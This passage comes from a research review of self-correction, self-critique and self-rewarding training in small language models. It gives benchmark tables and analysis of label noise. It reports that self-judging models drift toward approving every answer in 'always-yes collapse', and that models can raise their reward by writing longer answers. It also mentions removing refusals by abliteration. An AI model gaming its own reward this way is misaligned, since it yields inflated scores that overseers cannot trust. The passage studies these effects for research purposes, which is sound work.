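| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 80.8 → 72.3 | 21.7 → 20.9 | 84.8 → 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7 | 84.1 → 85.0 | 22.3 → 22.2 | 81.7 → 40.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 7 | 83.1 → 82.3 | 40.4 → 40.4 | 72.6 → 81.2 |
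| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 77.8 → 74.8 | 72.3 → 77.8 | 66.6 → 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 83.9 → 82.9 | 17.4 → 43.0 | 84.8 → 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 | 85.4 → 83.6 | 54.6 → 59.3 | 82.6 → 83.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 85.1 → 84.3 | 17.8 → 5.8 | 81.7 → 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 85.3 → 79.4 | 33.7 → 32.3 | 84.7 → 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | 87.2 → 87.1 | 79.5 → 86.1 | 80.5 → 81.7 |
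| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 | 84.1 → 74.5 | 95.5 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 78.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 | 88.0 → 87.4 | 92.5 → 92.2 | 64.2 → 71.5 |

The BoolQ results are the most trustworthy, because the first answers are about as good as expected from these models. Revision lowered accuracy for 12 of the 13 small models, compared with 8 of the 15 larger ones. Seven of the 12 lost less than one point, which may be noise, but three lost between 6 and 10 points.

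The large gains on GSM8K are doubtful. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points, going from 17% to 43% correct, but the same model solved 82% of these problems as a student in Laddha and colleagues' test. Something in the set-up, such as the prompt format or a short limit on the answer, probably made many of the first answers wrong, and the second attempt corrected some of them.

Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points largely because its starting accuracy was so low. Revision repaired 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers (35%) and damaged 44 of its 230 right ones (19%). At the same rates, a model with a starting accuracy of 82% would have lost about nine points. The rates might change with the starting accuracy, but the 25.5-point gain is no reason to expect an improvement under normal conditions.

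Token limits could account for some of the gains among models that reason at length before answering. In the GSM8K run of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the software cut off the reasoning at 1,024 tokens in 650 of 1,319 first attempts, then prompted the model for a final answer. A second pass gives such a model more tokens to finish its reasoning. The three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which gained 5 to 7 points, may have benefited in the same way. Olmo-3-7B's score did not change because the software kept the first answer unless the model issued an explicit command to change it, and in 432 cases it kept the answer by default.

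On Corr2Cause, three small models began with exactly the same score, 84.77%. Most likely, all three answered "no" to every question, and "no" is the right answer 84.77% of the time. No small model exceeded this score after revision. Olmo-3-7B and the others that improved may just have answered "no" more often when revising, particularly as the instruction told them to correct any answer that the premises didn't justify. Testing on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions would settle this.

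The wording of the revision instruction also affected accuracy. Tianzhu Zhang gave 11 models five different revision instructions for the same first answers to BoolQ questions. All five lowered average accuracy. The smallest loss came from a neutral instruction to double-check the answer and keep it unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Instructions that urged the model to switch its answer added more errors than corrections.

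Revision can still be useful if something other than the model decides when to use it. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%. When a separate classifier chose which answers to revise, based on signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer, accuracy rose to 86.0%. The revisions it chose corrected 276 wrong answers and made 106 correct answers wrong. But the classifier had to be trained on questions with known answers, and Tianzhu Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that the tuning and test questions were always separate.

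### Training small models to revise

Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina tried to teach small models to revise by training them on their own successful revisions. In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (2025), they trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) on 500 trivia questions from Natural Questions and tested them on another 500. The model wrote one or more answers to each question, then one or more corrections of each answer. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the corrections that improved on the original answer, then repeated the cycle.

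The software uses an answer key to select the training data, giving each answer a reward of 1 if it contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It keeps a correction only if its reward is higher than the first answer's. One variant also keeps corrections of right answers if they stay right. The model never judges whether a correction is an improvement. At test time it revises without the key, so the experiment tests whether small models can learn to revise from trusted labels.

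Training improved Phi-3-mini's answers. When the untrained model wrote the first answers, 29.4% of them were right, and the trained model's corrections raised this to 37.4%. When the trained model also wrote the first answers, the best version got 39.2% right before correction and 39.4% after. Almost all of the benefit now appeared in the first answers, although the training had covered only corrections, so a developer who wanted better answers could use the trained model and skip the revision.

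Qwen-2.5-1.5B did not learn to improve on its first answers. In every version that Moskvoretskii and colleagues report, its best accuracy after correction was no higher than its best accuracy before. With one answer and one correction per question, the first round produced no improved corrections, so there was nothing to train on. Taking more samples solved this problem, and the first answers then improved, but the corrections were still less accurate than the first answers.

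The scoring rule may inflate some of these results. Since an answer counts as right if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, a correction that mentions several candidates has more chances to match. With 500 test questions, differences of two or three points between versions may also be due to chance.

### Revising harmful answers

In harmlessness experiments, most first answers are bad because researchers give the model harmful requests and often use a model that tends to comply. Revision can therefore improve many answers and make almost none worse. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Detecting less useful answers or refusals of harmless requests would require separate tests.

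Kamoi and colleagues object that such tests don't start from the model's best first answer. In Constitutional AI, for example, the researchers didn't tell the model to avoid harm until they asked for the critique and revision. Putting that instruction in the first prompt might have prevented many of the harmful answers. This is a fair objection to calling the result self-correction, but it matters less for a developer who wants training data, since a harmless revision is useful whatever prompted it.

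Bai and colleagues tested whether writing a critique first improves a model's revisions by comparing them with revisions requested directly. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on human judgements of harmlessness scored the results. Smaller models generally produced more harmless revisions when they wrote a critique first. For larger models, the critique made no noticeable difference, although revisions that followed one always scored slightly higher.

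Small models benefited more, which is surprising because Saunders and colleagues had found that small models could not use critiques to improve their summaries. To improve a summary, a critique has to identify what is wrong with it, but when nearly every answer is harmful, even a vague critique can help by keeping the model's attention on harm while it rewrites. Bai and colleagues found that the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The benefit of a critique in this setting is therefore weak evidence that the model judged its answer well.

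Further revisions kept raising the harmlessness scores, but scores from a separate preference model trained on helpfulness fell. Bai and colleagues caution that preference models become less reliable at high scores, so the later gains in harmlessness may be smaller than they appear.

### Critique in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested the critique step on four small models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason at length. These models normally refuse harmful requests, so the researchers first removed most refusals by abliteration, which deletes a single direction in the model's internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, criticised its answers and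 rewrote them.

The two Llama-based models reduced harm the most. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B eliminated harmful answers in several of the six request categories. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B improved little. Each category had only 15 requests, so the results by category are rough: a single answer changes a category's harm rate by almost seven percentage points.

The models failed at judging answers, rewriting them, or both. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B mostly failed to notice the harm, and some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama-3.1-8B often noticed the harm but rewrote the answer badly, adding warnings and leaving the harmful content in. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B made both kinds of mistake.

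Chacón Menke and Phan suggest that the method's success depends on model architecture and reasoning ability, but abliteration may explain some of the difference. It barely affected the Llama-based models on benchmarks, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 74% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The altered Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered no when asked whether an action was wrong. It could still identify harmful situations in a multiple-choice format, which suggests that the form of the question caused part of its failure.

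That explanation is also incomplete. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored only 56% on the same moral test but had the best revisions, while Gemma-2-9B scored 72% and had poor ones. The other three models also received a separate instruction to act as an ethical evaluator during the critique, which Gemma-2-9B did not get because it has no built-in support for such instructions.

The experiment doesn't show how much the critique contributed. The revision prompt included an instruction to refuse politely if the question was harmful, so a model could produce a safe revision without using its critique. Asking for a revision without a critique, as Bai and colleagues did, would have separated the critique's effect from the revision prompt's.

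### Constitutional AI with Llama 3 8B

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) adapts both stages of Constitutional AI to Llama 3 8B. In the first stage, the instruction-tuned model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers and revised them. Zhang then fine-tuned the model on its revisions, using about 10,000 of the resulting exchanges. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful one. Zhang then used DPO to train the model on about 5,000 of these pairs.

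The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of that loss came in the second turn of the conversations, where the score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28. The first-turn score dropped only from 6.84 to 6.63. Some outputs ended in a loop, repeating slight variations on a polite farewell.

Xue Zhang traced the loops to the first stage. Many of the revisions contained strings of repeated emojis, and the model learned to repeat itself at the end of an answer. The procedure did not filter out these revisions, although a simple check for repeated characters might have caught them. Zhang proposes having another model clean up the revisions before training.

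Zhang describes the loops as model collapse and concludes that self-improvement is an emergent property, one that appears only in larger models. The design can't support this conclusion, because Zhang trained a model of only one size and compared it with the 52-billion-parameter model of Bai and colleagues, which differed in much more than size. Bai and colleagues started from an assistant trained on human feedback, revised each answer four times and mixed ordinary helpful answers into the fine-tuning data. Zhang started from a model tuned on answers written by GPT-4 and describes fine-tuning on the revisions alone, which could by itself make a model less helpful. Testing for emergence would require training models of several sizes with the same procedure and data cleaning.

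The results also can't show that a small model failed as a judge of its own answers. GPT-4o supplied all the preference labels, and Llama 3 8B judged its answers only when it wrote critiques. The evidence of failure is in its revisions, which contained junk that a better writer or a filter would have kept out. The drop in successful attacks can't be fully attributed to the model's own critiques either. Zhang compared the instruction-tuned model with the final one and gives no score for the model between the two stages, so GPT-4o's labels may account for much of the improvement.

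## Training runs on preference pairs the model labels itself

When a model labels its own preference pairs, its mistakes as a judge go straight into its training data. Researchers have run full self-reward loops on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models improve in almost every round when GPT-4 scores the results. On tests graded against an answer key, the gains are less consistent, and some small models get worse.

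### Self-Rewarding at 70 billion parameters

Yuan and colleagues tested the three versions of their Llama 2 70B model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 9.9% for $M_1$ to 15.4% for $M_2$ and 20.4% for $M_3$. GPT-4 also compared successive versions directly on 256 other prompts. $M_2$ beat $M_1$ on 55.5% of them and lost on 11.7%, and $M_3$ beat $M_2$ on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%.

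The average answer also grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the ratings, since longer answers tend to score higher. As a check, they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves without knowing which model had written them. Later versions again had a larger lead over a model with instruction tuning alone. This supports the trend, although the sample is small and people can also favour long answers.

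Although the loop made the model better at producing the kind of answer GPT-4 prefers, its accuracy fell slightly on tests with an answer key. Between $M_1$ and $M_3$, accuracy dropped from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions and from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this was because the training prompts had little to do with these skills.

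The model also became a better judge, mostly before the loop began. After instruction tuning alone, its rankings matched people's on 65.1% of pairs of human-written answers. Adding the grading examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of the loop then raised it to 81.7%. These figures don't measure how well the model ranked its own answers, which it has to judge in the loop.

### Meta-Rewarding at 8 billion parameters

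*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* has the most favourable results for a small model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same grading examples and ran the loop for four rounds. To stop answers from getting longer, they changed how Yuan and colleagues' procedure selects each pair. The "chosen" answer is the shortest of those with scores close to the highest, and the "rejected" answer is the longest of those with scores close to the lowest. For example, if the scores run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 10% of that range, any score of at least 4.8 counts as close to the highest.

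The full method also trains the judge. For each prompt, the software finds the answer whose eleven gradings differ most. The model then compares these gradings in pairs and picks the one in each pair that applies the scoring instructions more accurately, a role the paper calls "meta-judge". The best and worst gradings form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the pairs of answers.

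GPT-4 models scored both benchmarks in the table. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates that correct for length, and Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts.

| Stage | AlpacaEval, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After grading examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
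| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Even without judge training, four rounds raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 10 points. The gain on Arena-Hard was only 3 points, and each of those scores has a margin of error of about 2. Judge training added another 4 points on AlpacaEval by the fourth round. Performance on mathematics prompts improved only slightly.

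These gains are surprising given how poorly the model's verdicts matched GPT-4's. The researchers collected 170 pairs of answers from the original Llama model on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. After the grading examples, the model agreed with GPT-4 on 51.5% of them. During the loop, agreement stayed between 53% and 57% without judge training and between 55% and 59% with it. With only 170 pairs, the margin of error is about 7.5 points, so most of these figures are consistent with guessing.

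Agreement was somewhat higher on pairs like those used in training, which consist of the model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers out of seven. It started at 62% and reached about 64% by the fourth round with either method. A weak but consistent preference can still add up over thousands of pairs, because random errors push the model in different directions. The length rule may also have contributed, since it chooses between similarly rated answers without relying on the judge. If the judge and GPT-4 both give higher ratings to a certain tone or layout, the win rate would rise without any improvement in content. A blind comparison by people, like the one Yuan and colleagues made, would help rule this out.

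Training the judge also raised the grades it gave. The share of comparisons in which the meta-judge chose the grading with the higher score rose from 63% to 98% after one round. It also chose whichever grading came first 68% of the time, up from 44%. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones. Fractional grades such as 4.75 and 4.9 partly made up for this, although the instructions asked for whole points. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used answer pairs alone in the last two.

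### CREAM and scoring by answer key

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran self-reward loops on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 human-written examples to get $M_1$, then trained it for two rounds on pairs made from the best and worst of five answers. They measured accuracy on GSM8K and four tests of science and everyday reasoning, all with known answers. The 21,000 prompts included training questions from the same five tests.

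The researchers doubted that models of this size could follow a written grading prompt, so in the main experiments they computed the scores from the model's own probabilities. An answer's score is the gain $g(y)$ from the DPO loss, which is how much training has raised the answer's log-probability since the start. In the first round, the model therefore prefers the answers that fine-tuning on human examples made more likely.

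The table shows average accuracy over the five tests. Wang and colleagues based the trusted labels on a separate reward model and the answer keys.

| Source of labels | Llama 2: $M_1$ → $M_2$ → $M_3$ | Llama 3: $M_1$ → $M_2$ → $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 49.4% → 48.0% → 40.1% | 80.2% → 81.0% → 80.7% |
| CREAM | 49.4% → 48.8% → 50.5% | 80.2% → 81.7% → 83.4% |
| Trusted labels | 49.4% → 58.9% → 59.4% | 80.2% → 83.1% → 82.1% |

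Plain self-rewarding barely changed Llama 3's score and lowered Llama 2's by more than nine points, mostly in the last round. Llama 2's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, fell from 60% to 47%. Llama 2 gained ten points over the same number of rounds when it trained on trusted labels, so it could learn from preference pairs but could not label them well enough itself. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy also fell when the models graded answers in words, starting in the first round of preference training.

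This is hard to reconcile with *Meta-Rewarding*, where written grades worked for a Llama 3 model of similar size. That model had been trained on examples of good grading, and the software averaged eleven gradings per answer. The measures of success also differ. GPT-4's preference for a model's answers can rise while their accuracy stays level or falls, as happened with Yuan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model.

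CREAM tries to limit the damage from unreliable labels by checking whether successive versions of the model agree. The current model and the previous one both rank the five answers to each prompt, which gives ten pairs to compare. If they order eight of the ten pairs the same way, the consistency rate $C$ is 0.8. The software averages this rate over all prompts and uses it to mix the DPO loss with a copy that has the labels reversed:

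$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the model prefers the chosen answer with probability $C$. With $C = 0.8$, training stops widening the gap between the two answers once that probability reaches 80%, while ordinary DPO would keep widening it. Because $C$ is an average, CREAM treats a pair with a clear winner the same as a doubtful one, so the model learns less from every label, including the reliable ones.

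In the plain loop, successive versions of Llama 3 ordered only 39% and then 46% of pairs the same way, fewer than two unrelated rankings would on average. With CREAM, they agreed on 73% and then 92%. But two versions can agree because they share a mistake, and gentler training would keep them similar in any case. Wang and colleagues found that even with CREAM, the models' rankings were right no more than 70% of the time. For Llama 2, CREAM gained about one point over two rounds, compared with ten from trusted labels, so it mostly prevented harm.

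Self-rewarding methods have generally been weak at mathematics, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which has the model judge a solution step by step instead of as a whole. This can show where a solution goes wrong, but it requires locating logical mistakes, a skill that Tyen and colleagues found most models lack.

### Three sizes of Gemma 3 on logic puzzles

The loops described so far differ in model, prompts and scoring, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of model size. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) ran a single procedure on instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, and repeated it with correct labels.

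The task was Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that he and Ann are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had lied about him, which is impossible. So Bob is a knave, and Ann, who told the truth about him, is a knight. Software can check such answers exactly, and adding more people makes the puzzles harder.

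Qi and colleagues trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. For each training puzzle, the model wrote eight answers and judged each one correct or incorrect 16 times. With a threshold of 0.6, the software accepts an answer if at least 60% of the verdicts call it correct and rejects it if at least 60% call it incorrect. It discards the rest, then trains the model with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

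In a variant, the judge explains its verdict and the model rewrites the answer, up to four times. Each pair then consists of an answer the judge rejected and the revision it accepted. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved.

| Model | Before training | Threshold 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | With revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
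| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 38.4 | 40.7 | 39.6 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The 1-billion-parameter model got worse at three of the four thresholds and did not change with revision. Its one gain, 0.6 points at a threshold of 0.8, is about as large as the variation between repeated tests of the same trained model, and a developer without an answer key could not have known to use that threshold. These results contradict the claim in Qi and colleagues' abstract that such loops consistently improve on the base model.

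Before training, this model did little better than random guessing. A puzzle with $n$ people has $2^n$ possible answers, so guessing would solve about 7.1% of a test with equal numbers of puzzles of each size, and the model solved 7.8%. The scores are also close within the difficulty levels. On puzzles with two or three people, guessing would score about 19% and the model scored 20.9%. Many of its right answers may therefore have been lucky, with reasoning no better than in its wrong ones. If so, a judge that looks for flaws in the reasoning would have little basis for telling them apart. Training with true labels still raised accuracy on the two- and three-person puzzles to 32.6%, so the model could learn from correctly labelled pairs.

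The larger models gained much of the benefit of true labels. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 11.2 points with revision and up to 9.7 without it, compared with 15.6 with true labels. The 12-billion-parameter model improved by 5.3 points with revision, compared with 6.1 with true labels. Qi and colleagues describe the 12-billion-parameter result as 98.5% of the performance with true labels, but the model was already at 89% of that performance before training.

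In a sample of 100 answers by the 4-billion-parameter model, revising each answer once corrected 27 of the 41 wrong answers and made 12 of the 59 right ones wrong. Qi and colleagues report that the 1-billion-parameter model's revisions corrected wrong answers about as often as they made right ones wrong, especially on harder puzzles.

They suggest that a model needs an initial accuracy of roughly 30% before its verdicts become useful, but three models from one family are too few to establish such a threshold. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they also tested, rose from 17.3% to 19.4% with either method, compared with 30.6% with true labels. It has more parameters than Gemma 3 4B but achieved a much smaller share of the gain from true labels, so parameter count alone does not predict whether the loop will work.

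### What the verdict counts imply

Qi and colleagues also counted the two smaller Gemma models' verdicts on 50 right and 50 wrong answers to training puzzles, using a threshold of 0.6. The 1-billion-parameter judge accepted 32% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 52% of the right answers and 42% of the wrong ones.

The acceptance-rate formula turns these counts into an estimate of how good the training pairs were. It gives the share of right answers among those accepted, and the same reasoning applies to those rejected:

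$$\text{right among rejected} = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Taking each model's test accuracy on puzzles with two or three people as $p$ gives the following estimates.

| Judge | Accuracy $p$ | Right answers accepted, $r$ | Wrong answers accepted, $f$ | Right among "better" answers | Right among "worse" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.9% | 32% | 30% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0% | 52% | 42% | 67% | 57% |

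For the 1-billion-parameter model, the answers labelled "better" were right hardly more often than those labelled "worse". If the software drew one answer at random from each group, about two thirds of the pairs would contain two right answers or two wrong ones. In the remaining third, the right answer would be the one labelled "better" only 52% of the time. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this figure is 60%. An error rate of 40% is still high, but that model improved by almost ten points.

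These estimates are rough. With 50 answers of each kind, the ten-point difference between the 4-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rates has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the counts alone don't prove that it beat chance, though its gain from training makes that likely. The accuracy on training puzzles may also differ from the test accuracy used here. Since the counts pool answers to different puzzles, some of the difference could come from the judge recognising easy puzzles.

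The small model accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. This is a more serious problem than its rejection of too many right answers, which Qi and colleagues largely blame for its failure. A judge that accepted 32% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones would reject just as many right answers and still supply excellent preference pairs.

One round of training improved the larger judge considerably. The 4-billion-parameter model now accepted 62% of right answers and only 18% of wrong ones, although the training data contained no examples of judging. It had probably become better at solving these puzzles and could compare an answer with its own solution. The 1-billion-parameter model improved less, accepting 36% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones.

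The 4-billion-parameter model's gains soon shrank, even though a better judge should provide better pairs for the next round. Its best score rose from 40.7% after one round to 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. In the third round, three of the four thresholds gave results below 43.3%, so the last increase depended on choosing the right threshold. When Qi and colleagues used true labels for the second round instead, accuracy reached 53.2%. The model could still learn much from its own answers, but its judgments no longer identified which ones to learn from. The judge may have improved mainly on puzzles that the model had already learned to solve, where little was left to gain.

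Training on easy puzzles before harder ones worked slightly better than mixing them. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 44.8% when it trained first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. It reached at most 41.1% when all the puzzles were mixed from the start. Training on easy puzzles first with true labels in both stages raised the result to 53.3%.

### Differences between tasks and prompts

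The same model can be a much better judge on one task than on another. Qi and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B judge 60 answers to MATH problems and 60 to the puzzles, using four prompts. They checked its verdicts against those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the correct solutions. Gemma's verdicts matched Gemini's on 81–89% of the MATH answers and 53–60% of the puzzle answers, depending on the prompt.

Part of this difference comes from the share of answers that were right in each set. The published precision and accuracy figures imply that 42 of the 60 MATH answers were right, so labeling every answer correct would give 70% accuracy. On the puzzles, 27 of the 60 answers were right, so labeling every answer incorrect would give 55%. Gemma's accuracy on MATH was 11 to 19 points above that baseline. On the puzzles, it was at most 5 points above the baseline, and slightly below it with the prompt written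 specially for the puzzles.

These figures also give the acceptance rates when a majority of three verdicts decides. With the best prompt for MATH, the judge accepted 95% of right answers and 28% of wrong ones. With the worst, it accepted 93% and 44%, so the wording mainly affected how many wrong answers it accepted. On the puzzles, the judge accepted 59% of right answers and 39% of wrong ones with the most accurate prompt. With only 60 answers, many of the differences between prompts could be noise, but they were larger for Gemma 3 27B, whose accuracy on the puzzles ranged from 68% to 90%.

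The measured gains were smaller for mathematics, although these results might suggest that the loop would work better there. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on its own labels for 20,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and science questions. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500, a sample of MATH problems, and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables. It stayed at about 89% on GSM8K. Doubling the number of pairs to 40,000 helped little and lowered some scores.

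One reason may be that the model was already good at mathematics. The 60 MATH answers also came from different problems, so the judge's high accuracy may overstate its ability to choose between answers to the same problem. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model cannot reliably detect plausible but flawed solutions to open-ended problems. They acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effect of changing the prompts, because the OpenThoughts3 problems have no answers that software can check.

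### Success over 32 attempts

On the puzzles, training mostly made the model more consistent at solving those it could already solve sometimes. Qi and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B attempt each puzzle 32 times. It solved 78.0% of the puzzles at least once before training, and 77.4%, 78.2% and 78.8% after one, two and three rounds. Over the same period, the success rate for a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%. On MATH500, single-attempt accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, while the share solved within 32 attempts stayed at about 94%.

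The sharpening theory of Huang and colleagues predicts this. However, the puzzle result is weaker evidence than it appears, because blind guessing would solve about 60% of the puzzles at least once in 32 attempts, including nearly all those with two or three people. Lucky guesses are less likely to inflate the MATH500 figures, but these started at 93.8% and had little room to rise. Testing only hard problems whose answers are difficult to guess would show more clearly whether a loop can teach a model to solve anything new.

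### Collapse to constant approval

A judge can also deteriorate during training. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case in Command R7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The model supplied its own rewards, but it was trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO instead of on preference pairs.

The task was to follow instructions with several requirements. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each prompt into a checklist. A prompt for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel" would produce three questions: are there exactly three bullet points, is each about Paris, and is the word "travel" absent? The judge answered yes or no to each question, and the reward rose with the share of yes answers. Dash and colleagues measured the results on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that software can check by fixed rules.

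When Command R7B judged its own answers without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues attribute the drop to "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves almost every answer on every point. When the same model writes and judges the answers, it can earn a higher reward by writing better answers or by grading more leniently. The rising grades in the Meta-Rewarding experiment may be a milder form of the same drift toward leniency.

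Constant approval cannot fully explain the lower score, because GRPO does not favor any answer to a prompt when all of them receive full marks. The damage probably occurred earlier, when the verdicts still varied but no longer reflected whether the answers met the requirements. The training also lacked a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and such a penalty might have limited the decline.

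Dash and colleagues also used the initial model as a fixed judge throughout training. After 200 steps, the IFEval score was almost unchanged at 73.8%, so the initial model's judgments were evidently too weak to improve it. With GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model, as the judge, the score reached 82.4% in the same number of steps.

To stabilise the self-judging version, Dash and colleagues trained the model on checklist verdicts they knew were correct, and on its own verdicts when repeated votes largely agreed. They also penalised yes verdicts on answers that had failed at least one requirement. With eight votes per item, the score rose by about three points to 77.0% after 100 steps. This gain required correctly labelled verdicts, which a fully self-rewarding loop would not have.

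## What wrong labels do to preference training

In the training runs above, the error rates in the models' labels were not controlled. To isolate the effect of the errors, researchers reverse a known share of trusted labels and compare the results.

### Random flips in the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose people would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and a careless labeller then reverses each label with probability $e$, whatever the pair. A label favours A if A won and the label survived, or if B won and the label flipped. The recorded preference is therefore

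$$p_e = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

A preference model fitted to enough of these labels learns $p_e$ instead of $p$, and *ROPO* (2024) proves the same for DPO. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so flips shrink that difference. The table shows this for a pair in which people prefer A 90% of the time. The last two columns show how many times as many labels it takes to estimate $p$ as precisely as with clean labels, assuming $e$ is known.

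| Labels flipped, $e$ | Recorded preference for A | Learned score difference | Labels needed, evenly matched pair | Labels needed, 90–10 pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 | 68 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | – | – |

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives a bound on the estimation error that grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. When 40% are wrong, the factor is 5. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for that factor takes 25 times as many labels. The 25-fold increase is exact when both responses in a pair are equally likely to be preferred. When one response is preferred 90% of the time, it takes even more labels, because the labels would vary little without errors and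 the errors add most of the variation.

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the recorded preference for A stays above 50% and A still gets the higher score, but the difference between the scores shrinks. With $\beta = 0.5$ and enough clean labels, DPO multiplies the odds of the model writing A rather than B by 81. With 40% of the labels flipped, it multiplies them by only 1.9. That error rate is realistic for a small judge, since it matches the estimate above for Gemma 3 4B's labels on logic puzzles.

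For a judge that errs equally often on right and wrong answers, the factor $1-2e$ equals the difference between its acceptance rates, $r-f$.

### Random and systematic errors

More data can overcome random flips, but it makes a systematic error worse. Suppose the longer answer is the better one in half of all pairs. A judge picks the longer answer regardless of quality in 40% of pairs, and in the rest it picks the better answer 90% of the time. 74% of its labels then favour the better answer, the same share as with 20% random flips in the table.

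A preference model learns different things from the two sets of labels. With random flips, it scores the better answer 1.05 higher and gives length no weight. The length-biased judge prefers the better answer 94% of the time when it is longer and 54% when it is shorter. A model fitted to those labels adds 1.46 to the score for being better and 1.30 for being longer. A larger dataset makes both estimates more precise, but the weight on length stays nearly as large as the weight on quality. A language model trained on these scores can raise its reward by writing longer answers.

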